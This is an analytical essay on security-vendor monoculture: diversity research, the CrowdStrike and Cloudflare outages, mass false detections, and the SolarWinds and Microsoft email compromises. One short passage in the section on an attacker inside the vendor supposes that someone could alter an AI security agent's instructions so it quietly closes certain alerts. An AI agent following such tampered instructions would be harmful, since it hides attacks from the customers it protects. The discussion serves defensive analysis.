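The workshop favoured a monoculture because its experts believed that configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data to confirm this. They expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the settings were secure, so they also wanted automated diversity, such as having each computer place programs at random locations in memory. Birman and Schneider later defended this combination in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), which Layton cites in her case for large vendors.

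According to Schneider, automated diversity works only with some probability, and it often turns an attempted break-in into a crash. A crash is usually better than a stolen database, but in a security product, an attacker could switch off protection by crashing the sensor. Random memory layouts also don't prevent wrong verdicts from a detector whose code works correctly.

*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) uses simulations to model a network down to individual applications, library functions and parts of the operating system. It finds that diversity doesn't always improve the security of the whole network, because a poorly made version can do more harm than good. It also finds that assuming different versions have independent flaws overstates how much diversity hinders attackers. This fits the repair example, where correlation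 meant the small vendors had to be more reliable for diversity to help.

Chen, Cam and Xu (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*, simulated attacks during which the mix of software could change. Using more versions slowed the attacker and raised the cost of success, especially if defenders changed the mix after detecting an attack. Changing it on a fixed schedule helped only when the changes were frequent and widespread, which made them expensive. They warn that the results may depend on the settings they chose. An enterprise can't easily replace its security vendor after each attack, so it mostly can't use the strategy that worked best in the simulation.

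Where different products are installed matters too. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a study by Caballero and colleagues in which a few router technologies, arranged well, made a network more robust. By the same reasoning, giving neighbouring hospitals different vendors could be more useful than adding vendors at random.

### Why a buyer's best choice can hurt the group

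Stamp called monoculture a "tragedy of the (security) commons", because the internet would be safer with more diversity but individual buyers have reasons to choose the same product. The repair example shows how much harm one buyer's choice could do to others. When 1,000 customers of one vendor go down, the thousandth customer adds ten firm-days of downtime to the total. On average, it bears 5.5 of these itself, and the other 4.5 fall on firms that wait longer because of it.

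A firm that used a different vendor from everyone else would usually go down when crews were free, so it would save those 4.5 days in each failure. With a 2% chance of failure each year, the saving averages about two hours of downtime a year, which a cheaper bundled licence could easily outweigh.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that firms can rationally choose a more accurate shared algorithm and all end up worse off, even without a failure or an attack.

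They imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human judge or with an algorithm that is available to both. Judges make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is still available. The proof then has four steps:

1. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a judge, the firm that hires second does better with its own judge. Using the algorithm gets it the algorithm's second choice, whereas a judge may pick out a better candidate whom the algorithm underrated.
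2. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, this advantage shrinks. At some point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is equally well off with either method.
3. Just beyond that point, the algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it.
4. Each firm is now about as well off as it would be using a judge against a rival with the algorithm. But it would be better off still if both used judges, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind.

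A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and that a judge is half as likely to give a ranking for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The judge then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time. If the algorithm's factor is 0.46 instead of a half, it does so 60% of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires is:

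| | Rival uses a judge | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a judge | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is better in both columns, so both firms choose it and get 1.236. If both had used judges, they would have got 1.242. The loss is only about 0.5%, and a much more accurate algorithm would make both firms better off.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on this loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. When every firm chooses selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total. If other firms have already hired people who account for at least half of the value in the best outcome, that value isn't lost. Otherwise, more than half of it is still available, and firms could get it by switching their source of advice.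 If no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

The guarantee holds only if each source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. Otherwise, the loss can be unlimited. The condition is reasonable for job applicants but doubtful in security, because an attacker can keep changing a malicious file until the detector rates it safer than harmless ones.

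The hiring result also depends on competition for candidates. Two hospitals can both block the same malware without either settling for a second choice, so the mechanism in the proof doesn't apply directly to security vendors. But a security buyer can still make a sensible choice for itself without considering how its independence benefits others.

### Could one vendor supply the diversity?

Raghavan has since partly defended monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, address the objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. They reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so the same number of people will be unemployed whether firms use one algorithm or many.

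Hedden and Raghavan's argument doesn't work for security, because there is no fixed number of programs that customers must block. They acknowledge that it is weaker when everyone can make the same choice, and use film awards as an example. If one widely used detector mistakes a small software company's product for malware, the company could lose most of its corporate customers at once. If its customers used ten different detectors, it might lose only some of those customers.

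Hedden and Raghavan take a second objection, about learning, more seriously. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. If the better option is unlucky at first, everyone who shares that information may abandon it and never discover the mistake. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better option more often than groups that share information.

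This seems closer to security than their hiring model. Suppose a vendor's AI agent wrongly learns that a certain kind of alert is harmless and closes it for every customer. If nobody examines closed alerts, the vendor gets no evidence of the error. Another vendor's agent, with different early experience, might leave the alert open and find the attack. A single vendor could get some of the same benefit by having people investigate a random sample of closed alerts, and Hedden and Raghavan note that even a little randomness can be enough.

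Their main proposal is to combine many algorithms into an ensemble. In their hiring simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ensemble chose slightly better people than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The ensemble did best because every decision used all the available information.

The same could be true of detection. In the earlier example of two hospitals with independent detectors, joint misses were rare, but each hospital still missed one new attack in a hundred. If a vendor runs both detectors for both hospitals and blocks whatever either one flags, each hospital misses only one in 10,000, and the chance of a joint miss is no higher than before. However, false alarms could nearly double.

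The detectors must fail independently, which is hard to achieve if they learn from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when several models trained on one dataset will make the same mistake. Sometimes the cause is chance in training, and retraining with new random choices can help. In other cases the data lack the necessary examples, and only more data will help.

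Suppose a type of attack makes up one in 10,000 records. A random sample of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and every model trained on that sample may miss the attack. With 50,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. A vendor with a lot of telemetry can therefore be less likely to have such a gap than several small vendors, but when it does have one, running ten models trained on the same data won't necessarily fill it.

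An ensemble also protects only against errors in how individual models classify events. If one vendor delivers all ten models through the same sensor and update channel, a faulty file can still crash every customer's machines before any model has processed an event.

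## Vendor error: faulty updates and mistaken detections

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of detection content to its customers' Windows machines, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The cause was a small programming mistake, not an attack. Engineers had made the mistake months earlier, and several rounds of testing had missed it.

A vendor can also cause widespread damage without its sensor crashing. If its detector mistakes a harmless Windows file for malware, sensors may remove that file from every customer's machines. Faulty updates and mistaken detections can both happen without AI, but AI adds new files and models that can be faulty, and it can act on a false alarm before anyone has checked it.

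### How one file crashed Windows

The mistake dates from sensor version 7.11, which CrowdStrike released in February 2024. This version could detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The sensor had a built-in template with a field for each piece of information about the pipe. Engineers could write rules specifying what to look for in each field and send them out as detection content.

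The crash followed in five steps:

1. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.
2. At first this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which looked for something specific in the 21st field.
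4. The next time Windows notified the sensor of this kind of activity, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. The entries are memory addresses, so it took whatever data lay beyond the end of the list and treated that as an address.
5. The address was invalid, and because the code was running in the kernel, the whole machine went down.

Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, since the sensor loads early in startup and the faulty file was still on the disk.

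### Why the checks missed it

CrowdStrike had tested the template before using it, but all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. It also ran a stress test with a rule designed to match any value. The first few rules it sent to customers worked, but they had the same wildcard, so their success was no evidence that the 21st field was safe to use.

Before each release, a program called the Content Validator checks the new content. It compared the July rules with the template's definition, found 21 fields in both, and approved them. But the definition didn't match the sensor, and the validator couldn't detect the mismatch because it didn't run the rules in the sensor's interpreter.

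The failure of CrowdStrike's checks is a small-scale example of correlated failure. A single mistake got past several layers of checks because each one either used the wildcard or relied on the incorrect definition.

A staged rollout would probably have contained the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update. A common type of Windows activity triggered the crash, without any unusual settings, so even a small first group of machines should have revealed it. Delta Air Lines, which is suing CrowdStrike, alleges that a test on one computer would have been enough. But CrowdStrike staged only its sensor releases, not this type of content, so customers who had chosen to stay a version or two behind received the file as quickly as everyone else.

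CrowdStrike had a reason to send content quickly, because attackers change their methods and a rule that arrives after an attack cannot stop it. But delaying this update by a few hours would have added little risk for customers, who would have gone without two additional rules for one family of attacks.

### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. About 109,000 machines crashed for every minute the file was available. Machines that were off the whole time were not affected. The release came around midnight in much of the Americas, but in the middle of the working day in Asia and Australia.

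Microsoft estimated that the 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows devices. Yet airlines worldwide cancelled 5,078 flights that day, 4.6% of those scheduled. Chinese airlines and banks ran normally, and Russia and Iran reported no disruption. US sanctions keep many American products out of Russia and Iran, and China has tried to become self-sufficient in computing. These cases suggest that differences between countries can limit how far a failure spreads. They don't show that any of these countries is safer, because each may depend just as heavily on a domestic vendor.

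Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines that already had it. Some downloaded the corrected version during a restart, often after several attempts. For the rest, someone had to start each machine in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the company had encrypted the disk with BitLocker, a Windows feature, that person first had to type a 48-digit key unique to that machine. Some companies had stored these keys on servers that had also crashed.

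CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that on 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery. However, the figure includes sensors that never crashed. If a third of all sensors had crashed, a 1% shortfall could mean that 3% of those were still down.

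The best-known estimate of the outage's cost is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages. That figure covers the 500 largest US companies by revenue, except Microsoft. Kovrr, which models cyber risk, put the cost to the British economy at £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion. Both figures are estimates rather than totals of reported losses, and they cover different groups, so the worldwide cost is hard to determine. Some estimates run to tens of billions of dollars.

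### Why Delta took longer to recover

American Airlines had largely recovered by the evening of 19 July. United took three days to recover and cancelled more than 1,400 flights. Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days, more than all the world's airlines cancelled on the first day, and returned to normal only on 25 July.

Delta says that 60% of its most important systems, including backups, run on Windows, and that its staff had to reset about 40,000 servers by hand. The backups gave Delta redundancy without diversity, so they were little use against a fault that affected Windows machines.

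The servers only partly explain the delay. Delta's crew-tracking program was running again by about 11 a.m. on the first day, but it couldn't process all the changes that had built up, so Delta struggled to match pilots and flight attendants to flights. Crew members who reached the gate often used up their legal working hours while waiting for colleagues. Delta then had to cancel the flight, which left the crew and the plane in the wrong place for the next day.

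CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's outdated technology and said the airline had turned down offers of help. Delta replied that CrowdStrike's offers came too late. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said Delta relied more heavily on CrowdStrike and Microsoft than its rivals did, which CrowdStrike disputed. All three companies have a financial interest in who is blamed. But their explanations are compatible, since the faulty file stopped the servers and Delta's weak scheduling system could have prolonged the disruption by days.

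Delta put its losses at about $550 million, a tenth of Parametrix's estimate for all 500 companies. Most of Delta's cancellations came after its crew-tracking program was back online, which suggests that counting hours of downtime can badly understate the cost of a shared failure.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike published its root cause analysis on 6 August 2024, with a fix for each weakness it had found:

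| Weakness | Fix |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the sensor's inputs with the template's definition | The build software has counted them since 27 July |
| The sensor could read beyond the end of the list | A check added on 25 July prevents this, with an update for older sensors due by 9 August |
| Tests used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests now try a specific value in every field |
| The validator relied on the definition | Additional checks were due by 19 August |
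| Only a template's first rule went through full testing | Every new rule now does |
| New rules reached all customers together | CrowdStrike releases rules in stages, and customers can choose when and where to install them |

The first two fixes address the mistake CrowdStrike already knew about. Staged release is more valuable because it can limit damage from mistakes nobody has thought of. CrowdStrike says it watches each group of machines for crashes, slow performance and sudden jumps in detections before it sends a rule to the next group. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

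### A similar fault in a machine-learning system

The July 2024 outage came from faulty rules that engineers had written by hand, not from a failure of AI. CrowdStrike calls such content "separate and distinct" from the AI on its sensors. The company has an interest in protecting its AI's reputation, but the technical evidence supports its claim. The rules were text patterns, and machines crashed before the sensor could produce a detection result. Customers were better protected against a similar mistake in the AI, because they could delay the sensor releases that contained it.

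A model depends on files that someone has to produce, check and distribute. On 18 November 2025, one of these files caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely it is that each web request came from an automated program, or bot, rather than a person. The model needs a file listing the features it should consider. Cloudflare generates a new list every few minutes and sends it to its entire network, because bots change their tactics quickly.

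Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the feature list began returning duplicates from another part of the database. These increased the list from about 60 features to more than 200, the most that Cloudflare's software could accept.

The effect depended on which version of the software a server was running. The newer version crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Customers who had chosen to block bots would have blocked many real visitors.

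In both outages, one piece of software was designed around a limit that another piece did not follow. The file each company sent out contained data rather than program code, and it went everywhere quickly.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but customers spent days repairing machines. Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic, partly because its database alternated between producing good and bad lists, which made the failure look like an attack. Once its engineers found the cause, they could replace the list and restart the software themselves. Recovery from a failed AI detector in a vendor's cloud would probably be more like Cloudflare's. The failure could reach every customer at once, but nobody would have to repair each laptop in person.

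Wrong scores from a classifier are more worrying than crashes, because a crash is obvious. If a malware classifier scored every file as harmless, customers would see fewer alerts and might think there were fewer attacks. A large vendor should notice if detections stopped everywhere, but if the model missed only one kind of attack, the fault could go unnoticed for much longer.

Cloudflare's outage shows that a machine-learning product can fail in the same way as one built on hand-written rules. It is limited evidence of how often models reach wrong verdicts across many customers, because no wrong verdict caused the outage. The model received a bad list on the older servers and did not run on the newer ones.

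Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and to add ways to switch off a faulty feature quickly. Seventeen days later, before it had finished that work, it had another outage, which Cloudflare (2025) reports lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. Engineers had switched off an internal testing tool while trying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw called React2Shell. Cyber Daily reports that this change went to the whole network without a gradual rollout.

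### Outages at endpoint vendors since 2025

Endpoint security vendors also had outages in 2025 and 2026, but those described here did far less damage than CrowdStrike's. In most, customers' machines kept working while the vendor's cloud or management console failed.

SentinelOne (2025), a rival of CrowdStrike, reported a worldwide outage on 29 May 2025. Its customers' endpoints remained protected, but security teams couldn't reach their management console. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the cause was a flaw in a control system that SentinelOne was about to retire. When someone created a new account, the system deleted important network routes.

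SentinelOne had another service interruption on 20 October 2025 because of a failure at Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider. Pingoru's *[NA1] Service Interruption due to AWS Outage* (2025) records that it lasted 27 hours, although SentinelOne said that endpoints were still protected. The failure also affected many other companies. Competing security vendors that rent servers from the same cloud provider can therefore go down together even if they share no software of their own.

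When the vendor's cloud is down, a sensor can use only the rules and small models on the laptop, and staff can't open the console to investigate alerts or release isolated machines. Language-model agents that read alerts in the cloud would probably stop as well. An outage like this does little harm when there is no attack, but could be serious during one.

A fault at Microsoft can disrupt a customer's security and office software at the same time. On 12 November 2026, a hidden Windows defect caused servers that handle email connections to stop responding under heavy load. The fault wasn't in a security update, but Microsoft (2026) lists Defender, its security software, among the affected services, along with email, Teams and Intune, the tool many companies use to manage their laptops. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage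 hit 74 countries. A company that relies on Microsoft for both kinds of software could struggle to manage its defences while its staff can't email each other about the problem.

Defender had also malfunctioned on the endpoint itself that August. SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved* describes scans that crashed partway through until Microsoft sent out new detection content. Windows Central's *Microsoft Defender is crashing on some PCs, but there is a fix* lists five versions of the detection content that reportedly caused the crashes. It suggests, without confirmation, that Microsoft may have been rushing to block attacks on a new flaw called ShieldBreak. Unlike CrowdStrike's file, the faulty update mostly left the computers running and broke only their protection.

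### False alarms that removed real files

McAfee, then one of the largest antivirus companies, released a faulty file of virus definitions on 21 April 2010. The file caused McAfee's software to misidentify svchost.exe, a program that runs many of Windows' background services, as a virus. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains that the software then blocked and quarantined the program, which shut the machine down. Many machines restarted repeatedly.

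The software found a match and removed the file, as it was designed to do. The error was in the definitions, and it mainly affected Windows XP with Service Pack 3. But a Gartner analyst quoted by ITBusiness.ca estimated that half of enterprise machines ran that version. The affected machines also lost their network connections, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment. According to 404 Tech Support (2010), which reported on a talk by McAfee's chief executive, an engineer had altered the environment to match that of a government defence customer, and nobody had changed it back. As a result, the tests didn't reveal the problem with Service Pack 3. CrowdStrike's tests missed a fault 14 years later because they too left out the condition that triggered it.

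McAfee first estimated that the file had affected less than 0.5% of its consumer and business accounts, but one account can cover a whole company. AFP's *McAfee* (2010) cites reports of networks with thousands of machines down, and an analyst visiting Intel saw laptops crashing around him. Bruneau (2010) noted in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that a McAfee tool for updating many machines at once appeared to have spread the bad file faster. Criminals also set up websites that offered a fix but delivered malware.

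Microsoft made a similar mistake on 13 January 2023. A Defender rule meant to stop Office macros from misusing Windows functions began matching ordinary shortcuts, and Defender deleted them from Start menus and taskbars. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) explains that only customers who had set the rule to block were affected. Those who had set it to audit, which only records what the rule finds, kept their shortcuts despite the same false detections.

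Microsoft soon corrected the rule, but that didn't restore the shortcuts. Customers had to run a recovery script. Ten days later, the script had reached version 5.0 and could recreate many of the missing shortcuts, but not all.

A more recent false alarm began in April 2026, when DigiCert, a company that issues the digital certificates used to verify websites and software, revoked 60 certificates, some of which criminals had used to make malware look legitimate. Microsoft quickly added a Defender rule to detect malicious certificates, but the rule was too broad. After an update on 30 April, Defender also flagged and removed some of DigiCert's root certificates, which Windows uses to check all the others.

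*Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that some organisations believed the alerts and rebuilt their systems unnecessarily. Their mistake was understandable because DigiCert had just had an incident. According to *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026), a corrected update should have restored the certificates automatically. This made the error much easier to repair than the 2023 deletions, at least for customers who hadn't already wiped their machines.

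Both the DigiCert rule and Cloudflare's December change were urgent attempts to protect customers. As AI helps people find more software flaws, vendors will probably have to make such changes more often and more quickly.

### When software isolates machines without approval

When Defender or CrowdStrike's agents are allowed to isolate machines without approval, a false alarm can also cut healthy machines off the network. A hospital computer that can't reach patient records is about as useless to a nurse as one that has crashed. Vellante's warning about giving Falcon's AI more authority applies to this risk.

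Isolation is usually easier to reverse than a crash because staff can normally use the console to release the machine. A mistaken mass isolation might therefore last hours, whereas CrowdStrike's outage lasted days. The isolation could last longer if machines lost contact with the vendor's cloud or the console was down.

The main danger is that security software can act faster than vendors correct their errors. At QNET, Defender went from detection to isolation in 128 seconds. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty file, and Cloudflare took about three hours to stop sending bad lists. A vendor's software could therefore isolate every machine flagged by a bad rule before the vendor noticed the problem.

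A vendor's accuracy figures may not show the risk of many mistakes happening at once. If a vendor isolates 1,000 machines a day with 99% precision, about ten isolations a day are mistakes, or 3,650 a year. Few people will notice if these are spread evenly over the year and across thousands of customers, but if one bad rule causes all 3,650 on the same morning, several hospitals could lose most of their computers. The vendor could still report 99% precision for that year.

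Requiring human approval to isolate machines helps only if people recognise the false alarm. Suppose a rule wrongly flags an accounting program on 40 machines at each of 500 firms. Automatic isolation would take all 20,000 machines offline. If every firm required approval, and analysts at one firm in ten approved before the vendor withdrew the rule, 2,000 would go offline. The DigiCert case suggests that some analysts would approve.

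A limit on automatic action is a possible compromise. If the software could isolate five machines at each firm but needed an analyst's approval to isolate more, it would isolate 2,500 immediately and another 1,750 at the firms where analysts approved, for a total of 4,250. It could still respond within minutes to an attack that began on one laptop, but it would be slower to stop ransomware that had already reached 40 machines.

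AI agents could also prevent some of these mistakes. An agent investigating McAfee's alert might have noticed that svchost.exe came from Microsoft and was present on every healthy Windows machine. It could then have closed the alert before the software removed anything. This works only if the agent checks evidence that the faulty rule hasn't affected. An agent that treats the vendor's malware label as proof would repeat the error.

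Definitions and rules caused the mass false alarms at McAfee and Microsoft, so expecting the same from agents is reasoning by analogy. Agents may be less uniform than rules, but one change to their model or instructions can still affect all customers. A vendor can release that change in stages, as it would a rule, but wrong verdicts among the first customers to receive it are harder to spot than crashes, because a machine the agent has isolated by mistake looks much like one it has isolated to stop a real attack.

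## An attacker inside the vendor

CrowdStrike's faulty file reached millions of machines by accident. An attacker who took over a vendor's update system could use the same route deliberately. Customers might take much longer to notice such a vendor compromise than an accident, because a careful intruder would leave their machines working normally.

The best-documented cases come from businesses close to endpoint security. In 2020 Russian spies altered SolarWinds' network management software. In 2023 hackers linked to China read US officials' email through weaknesses at Microsoft, which is also the largest endpoint security vendor. In 2025 thieves copied business records from several security vendors through a sales chatbot.

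### Why a trusted supplier is a way in

A computer normally checks an update's digital signature before installing it. The signature shows that the update came from the vendor and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. It doesn't show that the update was safe at that point, so if an attacker alters it before the vendor signs it, customers' computers will accept it as genuine.

An attacker inside the vendor would gain more from security software than from most programs, because its sensor has deep access to each machine. The attacker could also use the sensor's telemetry to find the most valuable machines.

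An attacker who controlled the vendor's cloud might not need to alter the sensor's code. They could send detection content that made sensors ignore one malicious program, or change an AI agent's instructions so that it closed certain alerts. They could also cut a hospital's computers off from the network, or reconnect a machine that the hospital's staff had isolated. These possibilities follow from what the products can do, and none of the cases below involved any of these actions.

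### The altered update at SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, which businesses and government agencies use to monitor and manage their networks. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks, explains that administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" so it could observe many different systems. Attackers therefore valued it for much the same reasons they would value a security sensor.

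GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditor, dates the break-in to as early as January 2019. The US government later identified the intruder as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Almost two years passed before SolarWinds learned of it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Intruders are inside SolarWinds' network |
| October 2019 | They test whether they can add code to Orion |
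| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases altered versions of Orion |
| Late November 2020 | FireEye, a customer, investigates a strange alert |
| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds about the hidden code |

According to SolarWinds, the intruders added their own code while an automated system was turning the source code that programmers had written for Orion into a finished program. The source code itself was unchanged, so reviewing it would not have revealed the intruders' code. SolarWinds then signed the finished program with its genuine certificate.

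A staged rollout would have done little to stop this attack, because the first machines to receive the altered update still looked healthy. The code hidden in Orion imitated the product's normal network traffic, sent messages at unpredictable intervals, and stopped if it appeared to be on a machine set up for studying malware.

SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results. To go undetected, an attacker would have to make the same change in all three. This form of diversity within one vendor is well designed to prevent a repeat of the 2020 attack, but it wouldn't catch a change to the source code, because all three environments would then build the same bad program.

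### 18,000 customers reached, fewer than 100 exploited

SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, about 33,000 of whom used Orion, according to its filing with US regulators (Krebs on Security, 2020). Fewer than 18,000 may have had an altered version. SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update, though some news reports treated 18,000 as the number of hacked organisations.

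Part of the gap comes from how SolarWinds counted. The 18,000 were customers who had downloaded an altered version. Some never installed it, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the hidden code couldn't contact the intruders.

The rest of the gap arose because the intruders could choose whether to send further instructions when the hidden code made contact. SolarWinds examined a sample of internet records and concluded that they had done so for very few customers. GAO describes these customers as high-value targets, chosen mainly for espionage.

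Outside counts are similar to the one from SolarWinds, which had an interest in a low number. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the hack had compromised nine federal agencies and 100 companies. This slightly higher total may include victims whom the same intruders reached in other ways, since CISA found that they sometimes guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator accounts.

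A spy who hopes to read email for months has good reason to stop at 100 customers and leave most alone, because each additional victim might discover the attack. Suppose each exploited customer has a 1% chance of discovering it, independently of the others. With 100 exploited customers, the chance that nobody discovers it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 1,000, it is about one in 23,000.

An attacker who wanted to cause disruption could attack every machine they could reach. They might need only an afternoon, and discovery would then come too late to matter. The figure of fewer than 100 is a poor guide to the worst case because it reflects how many customers one spy agency wanted to target. The agency could probably have harmed thousands.

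Customers the intruders ignored still had to clean up. On 13 December 2020 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect affected Orion machines. If an organisation had the hidden code but no sign of further activity, CISA advised it to investigate, rebuild the server and change every password Orion had used.

### How FireEye found the intruders

FireEye, a security company, discovered the altered software while investigating a break-in to its own network. Mandia (2021) described the investigation to Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*. The investigation began with an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered this one.

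Over the following weeks, more than 100 FireEye employees worked on the case almost around the clock. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took apart the company's copy of Orion and found the hidden code. FireEye told SolarWinds about the code on 12 December and published ways to detect it the next day.

FireEye was slow to notice the intruders. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports that the intruders would work for a few hours, disappear for a week and then return. But Mandia testified that most victims had no idea of the breach until law enforcement or a company such as FireEye or Microsoft told them. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was concerned that the government's multibillion-dollar cyber defences had not detected the hack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited the discovery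 to FireEye's openness about its own breach, according to SecureWorld.

FireEye's discovery of the SolarWinds breach is good evidence for independent monitoring. The first clue was an alert about an employee's login, and that alert did not depend on SolarWinds. If FireEye had monitored its network with Orion alone, it would have been searching for the intruders with a tool they had altered.

But independence wasn't always enough. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes a Wired report that the US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a trial copy of Orion in late May 2020. The department asked Mandiant, which FireEye owned, to help find out whether someone had hacked the server, and also contacted Microsoft. None of the three recognised the scale of the attack, which continued for another six months.

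### From network management to threat detection

SolarWinds sold network management software, not threat detection. Its compromise shows how much an attacker can do from inside a trusted supplier, but not how likely such an attack is at an endpoint security vendor.

A compromised sensor would be worse in some ways. Many Orion customers escaped because they hadn't installed the update or their server had no internet connection. Fewer would escape a compromised sensor, because sensors receive detection content automatically and normally stay in contact with the vendor's cloud. Sensors are also on far more machines.

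Disconnecting the product would also be harder. An agency can probably manage without network management software for a few weeks, but if it disconnected its only security sensor, it would lose much of its ability to detect the intruders it was trying to remove. A company with a second vendor's product would still have some protection.

On the other hand, security vendors employ people who hunt intruders, and may be better at protecting themselves. FireEye's experience gives this some support, since its staff found what thousands of other organisations had missed, though only after several months. An attacker might also control only part of a vendor's systems. Someone who could change only CrowdStrike's detection content, which contains no program code, might crash sensors or stop them from detecting attacks, but would find it harder to run their own programs on customers' machines.

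### The theft of US officials' email through Microsoft

In 2023, intruders stole email from a system that Microsoft both supplied and sold security for. The fullest account of the theft is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel with members from government and industry.

When someone logs in to online email, Microsoft's identity system gives them a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The intruders had stolen a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so they could sign their own tokens. These tokens should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but because of a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked them, they also worked for companies and government agencies. The Board found that the intruders could open almost any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

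The intruders used this access against 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the intruders limited themselves partly to avoid detection, as a spy would in the earlier calculation.

Microsoft had intended to retire the stolen key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys by hand, and that year it stopped replacing them after a major cloud outage linked to the process. Leaving old keys in place avoided further outages of that kind but left customers more exposed to an attack.

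When the Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. It suspected a connection to a break-in in 2021. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company, in 2020 and later given one of its engineers access to the corporate network. Microsoft believes the same hackers had already compromised the engineer's device, which they used to enter the network. No direct evidence links this to the stolen key, but the break-in shows a risk in the many acquisitions that security vendors make, because each can connect an already compromised machine to the buyer's network.

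The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the 2023 theft, because the department paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to individual mailboxes. Its security team had written a rule, known as Big Yellow Taxi, to flag unusual entries. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been normal. The team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft.

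Few other victims could have done this. The Commerce Department didn't have the premium licence, so Microsoft had not collected the detailed records and couldn't supply them afterwards. British victims also lacked these records. Few organisations that had the log analysed it closely, and the Board noted that smaller ones would find this difficult.

The State Department's monitoring was less independent than FireEye's, because the department wrote the detection rule but Microsoft supplied the log. The rule still worked because the intruders couldn't avoid leaving entries in that log, as CISA concluded after imitating the theft. An attacker who could also alter Microsoft's logs might have remained hidden.

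Having one supplier helped once the State Department had raised the alarm. Microsoft could search its records across customers, identify the other 21 organisations and cancel the stolen key for everyone at once. But those customers also had to rely on Microsoft to explain how the hackers had obtained the key. It published a probable explanation in September 2023 and told the Board in November that this was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the public version until the following March.

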